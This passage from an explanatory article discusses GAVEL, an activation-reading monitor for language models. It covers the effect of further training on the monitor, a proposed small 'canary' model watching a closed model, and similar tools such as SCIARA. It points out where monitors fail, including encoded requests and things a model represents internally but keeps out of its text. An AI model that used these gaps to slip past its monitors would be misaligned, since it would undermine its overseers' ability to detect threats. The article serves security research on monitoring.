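Hurd discussed what happens when an owner trains a model further, which the GAVEL paper does not cover. According to Hurd, such training usually leaves the first 90% of layers unchanged, so a monitor that reads those layers would keep working. The layers GAVEL reads in Mistral-7B end at layer 26 of 32, so they would be unaffected if that is right. But many common methods of further training adjust every layer, and an owner who uses one should at least rerun the tests.

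Hurd suggests that businesses renting closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini could run a small open model alongside as a "canary", giving it the same text and monitoring its activations instead of the closed model's. According to the notes, Hurd gave no evidence that a small model's activations predict what a large one will do.

GAVEL's results provide some evidence for a narrower version of the idea. GPT-4.1 wrote the main test conversations and Mistral-7B processed them, which is almost exactly the arrangement Hurd describes. So a business that can't read its chatbot's internal activations could probably use GAVEL's rules by having Mistral-7B read the chatbot's conversations. GAVEL would then be a text monitor, and it would add far more overhead than the 1% the team measured, because the business would have to run a whole extra model.

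The canary would fail in the cases where reading activations is supposed to help most. If a user sends a request in a code that the large model can decode and the small one can't, the canary's activations will show confusion rather than a threat. The canary also can't reveal anything that the large model represents but doesn't put in its text. Hurd seems to accept that the canary is second best, since the talk argued that anyone serious about security needs to run models on infrastructure they control.

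Other companies are working on related ideas. At the same conference, Mohamed Nabeel of Palo Alto Networks presented SCIARA, an open-source library that applies YARA-style rules to the meaning of text. According to *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (2026), it can check millions of web addresses a day at a small fraction of the cost of a language model. Like other text monitors, SCIARA needs no retraining for each chatbot, which makes it closer to YARA than GAVEL is. ObjectSecurity announced a talk for the BSidesSF 2026 conference on using a model's attention patterns to detect unsafe prompts that moderation classifiers miss.

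### Since Black Hat

SC Media described GAVEL as a research project in July 2026, and it still seems to be one as of early December. No company, government or standards body appears to have announced that it uses GAVEL, and GAVEL doesn't seem to have had a major new release since the conference. Starseer's YARA module doesn't seem to have appeared either.

Four months is a short time for a security tool to spread, and a company using GAVEL privately might have good reason not to reveal it to attackers. But a shared library only works if people contribute in public. The code is free and running it takes little computing, so the main obstacle is probably that few organisations both control their own models and have staff who want to write rules for them. The large AI companies control their own models, but they already have their own probes and so need a community's texts less.
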